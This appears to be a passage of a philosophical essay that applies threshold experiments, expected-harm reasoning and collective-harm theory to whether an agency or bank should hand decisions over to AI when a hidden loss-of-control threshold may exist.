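When the threshold may already be behind, one more transfer can do harm in two ways. It may trigger the loss, or it may enlarge a loss that is already on its way. Liski and Salanié weigh both possibilities. If we leave out their discount for losses that come later, the expected harm of one more step is

(1 − legacy) × hazard × loss + legacy × extra loss.

For the agency with a silent threshold, the first part is 0.82 × 0.00024 × 100,000, or about 20 units. If each further transfer also adds 50 units to a loss already under way, for example because there is one more service to rebuild, the second part is 0.18 × 50 = 9 units. The total is about 29 units, nearly three times the gain.

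A higher legacy can justify either more caution or less. A skater who turns back before the ice breaks has a shorter distance to cover afterwards. Likewise, if the agency could cut the eventual loss from 100,000 to 80,000 units by taking back 100 decisions, it would give up 1,000 units of gain but save an expected 0.18 × 20,000 = 3,600 units. Liski and Salanié show that when retreating limits the damage like this, a higher legacy calls for a stronger retreat. The planner may later start moving forward again, because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that one is on its way.

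If retreating would not reduce the damage, a higher legacy makes their planner *less* cautious, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the planner can enjoy the benefits until then. Guillouet and Martimort find a similar effect once the decision-maker is almost certain of having passed the tipping point. An official could use this reasoning to defend every remaining transfer, but only with strong evidence that the agency has already lost control. An 18 percent chance that it has is far too low, because the next transfer still has at least 20 units of expected harm.

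### Groups that share a threshold

When many organisations share a threshold, each also has to guess what the others will do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how people behave in this position with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the other ten at 1 euro each. Each chip paid every member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost about 15 euros. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

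Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of them reached it. The other 20 knew only that a spinning wheel would set the threshold between 100 and 200 after they had bought their chips. Sixteen of these groups bought so few that they were certain to lose. The other four still had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all four lost. Groups with a known threshold bought just over 150 chips on average, while the others averaged fewer than 80. Half the groups in each set were also uncertain about the size of the loss, but this made no significant difference.

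The arithmetic of the triggering argument helps explain these results. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else is buying 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves 1 euro and loses 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range has only a 1 in 100 chance of saving the group, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the chip is worth 20 cents to the buyer and costs 1 euro, so a student who cared only about their own money would not buy it. It is worth 2 euros to the whole group of ten, so a student who counted everyone's expected loss would buy it.

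In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the width of the range, with 500 participants in all. They predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips, because a chip would then be worth less to its buyer than it cost.

| Threshold | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss |
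| 145 to 155 | Four removed the risk entirely, and six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping |
| 140 to 160 | All ten lost |
| 135 to 165 | All ten lost |
| 100 to 200 | Nine were certain to lose, and one had a 7 percent chance of escaping |

The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those in the earlier paper, apparently because they come from the same groups, so they don't independently confirm it. The new result is the contrast between the two narrow ranges, where moving each end by only five chips turned partial success into complete failure.

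Later evidence is less clear-cut. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, put 750 people into groups of five for a ten-round game. Each player started with 40 tokens, and players in a group that missed its threshold lost 90 percent of what they had left. Not knowing the exact threshold reduced total contributions when the threshold averaged 150 tokens but made little difference when it averaged 100. Li and colleagues mention another experiment that gave the theory limited support, although participants contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive.

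Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through the game that the threshold was higher than they had thought, and gave them a narrower range. These groups contributed more than groups that received no warning and continued to aim for the lower threshold. But having already spent half the game aiming too low, they did not contribute significantly more in total than groups that had faced a wide range around the higher threshold from the beginning.

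*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate less when they do not know where a threshold is than when they do, but more than when there is no threshold. A vague warning about losing control to AI might therefore produce some restraint, though probably too little.

The students all knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, whereas organisations that delegate to AI, such as banks that automate their lending, do not know whether the economy has one. However, banks can watch one another for years, and governments can impose rules on them. Barrett and Dannenberg think that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need enforcement to cooperate, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A comparable rule for delegation might require every bank to keep enough trained staff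 to assess a fixed share of its loans without AI. Each bank would then have a reason to comply even if its own restraint was very unlikely to determine whether a threshold was crossed.

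## Whether a small expected harm makes a step harmful or wrong

An official who accepts the managers' estimate believes that handing over parking appeals has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the agency a loss of 100,000 units. Most likely nothing will go wrong, and the residents will never hear that they were at risk. The official might therefore concede that the transfer has an expected harm of 20 units but deny that it harms anyone or is wrong.

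### Whether being at risk is a harm

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who enters her housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the sleeping housemate, and leaves. The gun does not fire, and she never does this again. Philosophers call this a *pure risk* because it never results in injury and the person at risk doesn't know about it. Bowen assumes that the act matters morally and asks whether it harmed the housemate.

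One argument that exposing someone to a risk harms her is that people want not to be at risk, so a shooter who endangers her frustrates that desire even if she is never injured. Zhou (2024) defends this account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that most writers deny that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm. Bowen objects that people usually want to avoid a risk only because they want to avoid the injury, so if the injury never comes, frustrating their desire to avoid the risk does not harm them.

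In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani makes a narrower claim about risks intentionally imposed on people without their consent. As Bowen explains it, such a risk harms people by setting back their interest in dignity. Bowen replies that a falling tree does the same harm whether the wind or a person brings it down, so it would be strange if the risk of being hit were harmful only when a person created it.

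Another of Bowen's arguments applies to any account of why risk is harmful. Suppose Ana has a 50 percent chance of an electric shock and Ben a 25 percent chance. Both then get the same shock, which does 100 units of harm. If being at risk is itself a harm in proportion to the chance, Ana has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, although most people would say they suffered equally. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein suggests that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both end up with 100. But then the shock made Ana only 50 units worse off and Ben 75, and it is hard to see why the same shock should do less harm to the person who was more likely to get it.

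In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson treats a harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, and counts safety among people's interests. In his example, Beth has a heart condition that could kill her under stress, but she never comes under such stress or learns of the condition. Rowe had argued in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests. If someone fires a gun that they believe may hold a bullet, but it holds only a blank, the risk exists in the shooter's mind and does nothing to the target. Stefánsson answers by counting only *objective* risk, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after learning all the relevant facts. Facts about Beth's heart determine this probability, just as facts about the air determine its temperature, so the risk can set back her interest in safety even if nobody knows about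 it.

This defence covers fewer transfers than it might seem to. The managers' figure of 1 in 5,000 mostly reflects their own ignorance. An ideal reasoner who knew everything about the agency's staff, contracts and software might see that the agency could recover from all 1,000 transfers, and so put the chance at zero. In that case, transferring parking appeals would do no harm, even on Stefánsson's view. But if the transfer removed the last clerks who could run the old system, the ideal reasoner would see that recovery had become less likely, and Stefánsson could say that the residents were already worse off.

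Few decisions about delegation would depend on who is right. If being at risk were a harm as large as the expected harm, the official would have to count 20 units for the exposure and another 20 for the possible loss. The break-even chance would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which would change the verdict only for transfers whose chance of causing the loss is between those figures. Rowe and Bowen also agree that imposing a pure risk can be wrong, so people can object to a reckless transfer without showing that the risk harmed someone.

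### Broome's case for expected value

Broome argues that people who cannot know the results of their acts should choose by *prospects*. A prospect consists of all the results an act might have, each with its probability. His main example, which Kabir Bakshi's *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* sets out in detail, is a Sunday drive for fun. Weather is chaotic, so the exhaust from the drive will eventually change when and where typhoons form, and therefore who lives and who dies. Nobody will ever know who was saved or killed, and the drive is about as likely to do good as harm. But more carbon dioxide makes the world more dangerous on average, so driving has a slightly worse prospect than staying at home.

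In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, Broome roughly estimates that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about 4 hours on average, in total across the world's population. A European who emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime therefore takes about three months of life from others. For the 40-kilometre drive, Broome's rate gives a loss of about three and a half minutes of life, compared with 5.4 hours by Hiller's method. The two estimates differ almost a hundredfold, although scientists have modelled the climate for decades. An estimate for one transfer of work to AI would be far less certain than either.

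Bakshi argues that Broome's reasoning condemns too much. People breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so on this reasoning it seems they ought to skip a breath whenever they easily can. Breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took from the air, but Bakshi thinks Broome cannot use this reply, because Broome cares only about expected harm. I think he can, since the expected harm of a breath depends on how much carbon it adds to the air overall.

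At Broome's rate, even a breath that did add carbon would take away less than a thousandth of a second of life, which is too little to justify the effort of skipping it.

Bakshi also points out that staying at home changes the weather too, and whatever the driver does instead might lead to a typhoon. Refraining therefore seems to carry an expected harm as well, and the driver does wrong either way. But expected value compares the options. Both choices affect typhoons unpredictably, and those effects cancel out in expectation, leaving the average damage from the extra carbon dioxide. The dangers of refusing to delegate may not cancel out as completely.

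### When refusing is risky too

The agency's figures don't yet include any danger from keeping decisions with people. Suppose that if AI took over parking appeals, the clerks who handle them would move to the child protection office, which is short of staff. If they stay where they are, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the office misses an emergency, which would cause 30,000 units of harm. Refusing to delegate the appeals then has an expected harm of 30 units.

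If *g* is the gain from a transfer, *H* its expected harm and *R* the expected harm of refusing it, the value of going ahead rather than refusing is

*g* + *R* − *H* = 10 + 30 − 20 = +20 units.

| Expected harm of refusing | Expected harm of transferring | Gain | Value of transferring rather than refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | +20 |

The verdict changes if refusing has an expected harm of more than 10 units, which here means the office has more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing an emergency. Refusing can also be more dangerous in practice. It apparently was for Claude Code, where the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

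The danger of refusing one transfer does not justify making all of them. Suppose the first 100 transfers free enough clerks to fully staff the child protection office, and each of these transfers is worth 20 units, for a gain of 2,000. The other 900 do nothing for child protection and lose 10 units each, so the full handover loses 7,000 units overall. The agency should make only the first 100 transfers.

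It also matters who gains and who bears the risk. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* discusses Broome's view that people have a duty of justice not to harm others for their own benefit, and that this duty usually outweighs the aim of improving the world. If the same duty applies to risks, an agency cannot justify endangering its residents just because doing so saves it money. But protecting children isn't a benefit to the agency, so an official could disregard the 10 units saved and still weigh the 30 units of danger from refusing against the 20 from going ahead.

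Nefsky raises a related problem by supposing that each of the thousand torturers gets a back massage for taking part. One torturer adds so little expected pain that the massage may be worth more, in which case expected value reasoning permits all of them to go ahead. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell replies that a tiny increase in pain could outweigh a short massage if the pain lasted for decades. If the massages together really do outweigh the pain, the case becomes about whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's agony, rather than whether one person makes a difference. An agency would face that question if a transfer saved a million residents a minute each but caused one family to lose its home.

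In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) thinks a person's degree of responsibility matters too. Someone who dumps toxic waste near a town may act wrongly even if the waste never reaches the water supply, because dumping it puts residents at risk. Cullity estimates that the expected harm from the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country is at least a quarter of a death, plus 290 cases in which a person needs emergency aid or loses much of their livelihood. Offsetting those emissions would cost Cullity about 500 dollars a year, so failing to offset them looks as bad as dumping the waste.

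But noise makes aggressive people slightly more violent, and someone who talks loudly in the street bears little responsibility if a stranger then attacks a passer-by. Cullity infers that the less responsible people are for a possible harm, the less they have to give up to prevent it. Still, blaming one person does not clear another. If a kidnapper threatens to hurt a hostage unless everyone keeps quiet, a bystander who insists on talking has to answer for it, although the kidnapper remains fully responsible. Similarly, if handing over parking appeals were disastrous only because managers later dismissed the reserve clerks, the managers would bear most of the responsibility, but the official would still have to answer for the transfer if the dismissals were already planned.

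### Ignoring tiny chances

The official might instead argue that a chance of 1 in 5,000 is too small to count. Counting very small chances can produce implausible expected values. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 euros if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 euros on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each result adds 1 euro to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even 100 euros to play. A player who ignored all chances below 1 in 1,000 would count only the first nine results and value the game at 9 euros, which seems much more sensible. Bakshi cites Monton, who uses cases like this to argue that it is irrational to take such small chances into account, and Wilkinson, who defends the opposite view.

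Officials deciding whether to delegate have a practical reason to want a probability cut-off. A critic could claim that handing over parking appeals has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a billion billion units of harm, which is an expected harm of a million units, and nobody could prove the critic wrong. A supporter could just as easily invent an enormous benefit.

But a cut-off also excludes real dangers. Broome notes that estimates of the social cost of carbon leave out the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation, because economists have no adequate way of valuing such a loss. He thinks a proper estimate would have to include that chance.

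A sequence of steps makes the problem worse. Suppose the agency ignores every chance below 1 in 1,000. Each of its 1,000 transfers has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, so each time the agency ignores the danger and counts only the gain of 10 units. It ends up accepting a 20 percent chance of losing 100,000 units. A lower cut-off would not solve this. At 1 in 10,000 the agency would notice the danger, but if it split each transfer into ten smaller ones, each would have a 1 in 50,000 chance and the agency would ignore the danger again.

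Applying the cut-off to whole plans doesn't solve the problem, because the managers could split the handover into small plans. A plan for the full handover has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, far above 1 in 1,000, so the managers would have to count the risk and should reject the plan. But a plan for only four transfers has a chance of 0.0008, which is below the cut-off, so they would count its gain of 40 units and ignore its expected harm of 80. They could adopt another such plan each month, and after 250 plans they would have handed over everything.

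To prevent this, the managers could count earlier transfers as well and stop when the total reached 1 in 1,000. This risk budget would limit the danger, but it would forbid the fifth transfer even though the fifth was no more dangerous than the fourth. The managers would also have to record a chance of 0.0002 for every transfer to know how much of the budget they had used, so they could no longer ignore chances of that size.

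The budget doesn't help if many organisations share the danger. Suppose 1,000 agencies each plan a single transfer, and together these carry a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe for the whole country. Each agency's entire plan carries only a 0.02 percent chance, so the rule allows every agency to ignore it. The government could apply the cut-off to all the agencies together. But if it kept combining plans, the total risk would almost always exceed the cut-off, and the rule would hardly ever allow anyone to ignore a risk.

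Officials can still save time by ignoring a risk whose expected harm is tiny compared with the gain. If a transfer has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the agency's catastrophe, its expected harm is 0.01 units, against a gain of 10. Repeating such a transfer 1,000 times multiplies both figures by 1,000, so the gain remains far larger. The official can ask for evidence before accepting the critic's one-in-a-trillion probability of disaster.

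*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* suggests another way to assess risk, based on what is normal as well as what is probable. An official who took this approach might disregard a disaster that would require a bizarre series of accidents, but not one that would require only that a dozen clerks leave for better jobs.

### What a group does together

If the agency is certain to make the other 999 transfers and would lose control after 640, expected harm gives the official no reason to refuse. Some philosophers think the transfer could still be wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

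Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what makes an act part of the set that causes the harm. The official could say that transferring parking appeals made no difference to the loss of control and so was not among the transfers that caused it. Parfit tried to answer this with further principles, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

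Vance argues in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* that an act is wrong, unless something outweighs this, if it makes someone part of a group that does severe harm, and the person intends or foresees the harm and could refrain without much sacrifice. In Vance's example, four people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, although three would be enough. They say truthfully that they only want some light exercise. A passing jogger joins in for the same reason, and the person in the car dies. The jogger makes no difference to the outcome and intends no harm, but helping still seems clearly wrong.

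This principle implies that the official's transfer is wrong when the agency is sure to lose control, which is exactly when the transfer's expected harm is zero. Vance adds that the duty to refrain weakens as the harm becomes less certain. The managers think there is only a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so they have a weaker reason of this kind to refrain than the jogger did.

The principle can also seem too strict. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines an airport so noisy that passengers miss their flights, where someone says loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." He sees nothing immoral in the remark. Vance finds the original case unclear, but thinks the remark would be wrong if the speaker knew that the noise would make a courier carrying a kidney for transplant miss a flight. This verdict is harder to accept than the one about the car.

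On Christopher Kutz's account, as Nefsky describes it, people act together as a group when each intends to do their part in a shared project. Officials who carry out a planned handover fit this description better than drivers, who share no project. But Kutz's account may show only that the officials are accountable afterwards. In one of his examples, two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology. Likewise, an official whose transfer made no difference might owe the residents an explanation, or help with the recovery, even if it wasn't wrong to make the transfer.

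Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that appealing to participation doesn't solve the problem by itself. If people can participate just by expressing support, someone asked to give water to the thirsty could hold up a friendly banner instead. Similarly, an official could approve the transfer and attach a note of concern. Nefsky thinks a reason to refuse the transfer itself has to come from what refusing could do for the outcome.

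Cullity disagrees, citing cases in which people have already agreed to hold back. Suppose a carbon tax has reduced emissions so far that one more person's emissions have no expected harm. Someone who keeps emitting without paying the tax still acts unfairly, because everyone else accepted a burden to achieve that reduction. The same could be true of the banks that keep loan officers to preserve the country's skills. If 30 banks have agreed to do so and 20 would be enough, the country loses nothing when one secretly automates, but that bank saves the cost of its staff while relying on the others to pay for theirs.

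People sometimes argue that their only duty is to support better rules. Cullity compares them with Londoners who burned coal before the Clean Air Act of 1956 and could have said that reducing the smog was Parliament's job. Cullity agrees that people have a reason to join efforts to change the rules, but denies that this excuses them from doing anything else.

### Helping without making a difference

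Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a Hillary Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress towards a victory, although she doesn't expect it to decide the election.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions for helping. For the agency, they mean that refusing a transfer can help to prevent the loss of control if two things are still possible:

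1. The agency loses control, at least partly because too few officials refuse.
2. The agency keeps control, at least partly because enough of them refuse.

If the outcome is already settled, refusing cannot help. Asker gives the example of passengers who bail water out of a leaking ship with buckets, not knowing that automatic pumps are certain to start in time. The passengers may bail out enough water to save the ship before the pumps start, but the ship was never going to sink, so none of them helped in Nefsky's sense.

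Her view therefore agrees with the expected-harm view, and disagrees with Vance, about an agency that is certain to lose control whatever the official does. It goes further than the expected-harm view if some collective harms have no threshold, as Nefsky believes. No single transfer then has any chance of triggering the loss, but each refusal can still help to prevent it while the outcome remains open.

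Asker accepts this as an advantage but doubts that helping gives people a strong enough reason to act. Nefsky herself says the strength of the reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute and how open the outcome still is. Whether an agency keeps control may depend much more on its budget, its suppliers and the law than on parking appeals. If so, the official has only a small chance of making a small contribution, and Asker sees no grounds for giving that more weight than a small chance of making a difference. Nefsky could reply that a helpful act makes actual progress, as each drop brings the thirsty men closer to relief. Asker answers that a defender of expected value could equally describe raising the chance of a good outcome as progress.

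Asker also asks which acts count as the same type. In the water cart case, pouring in a pint is the type of act that relieves thirst if everyone does it. Pouring in nine tenths of a pint must surely count too, but if each person gave a single drop, the men would stay thirsty. Nefsky's view doesn't make clear where the cutoff falls. An agency would similarly struggle to decide whether "handing over a decision" includes the parking appeals from one street. Asker grants that the problem is less serious if larger contributions give stronger reasons, but the official would then have to estimate how much each transfer contributes, which is about as hard as estimating its expected harm.

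*What Is the Point of Helping?* objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that people may therefore have no reason to help in any. Asker is less pessimistic and suggests that different accounts may suit different situations. An official who doesn't know how many transfers will follow can decide by expected harm. A bank that has promised to keep its loan officers, and knows that enough others will keep theirs, needs a different reason to keep its promise, such as fairness.
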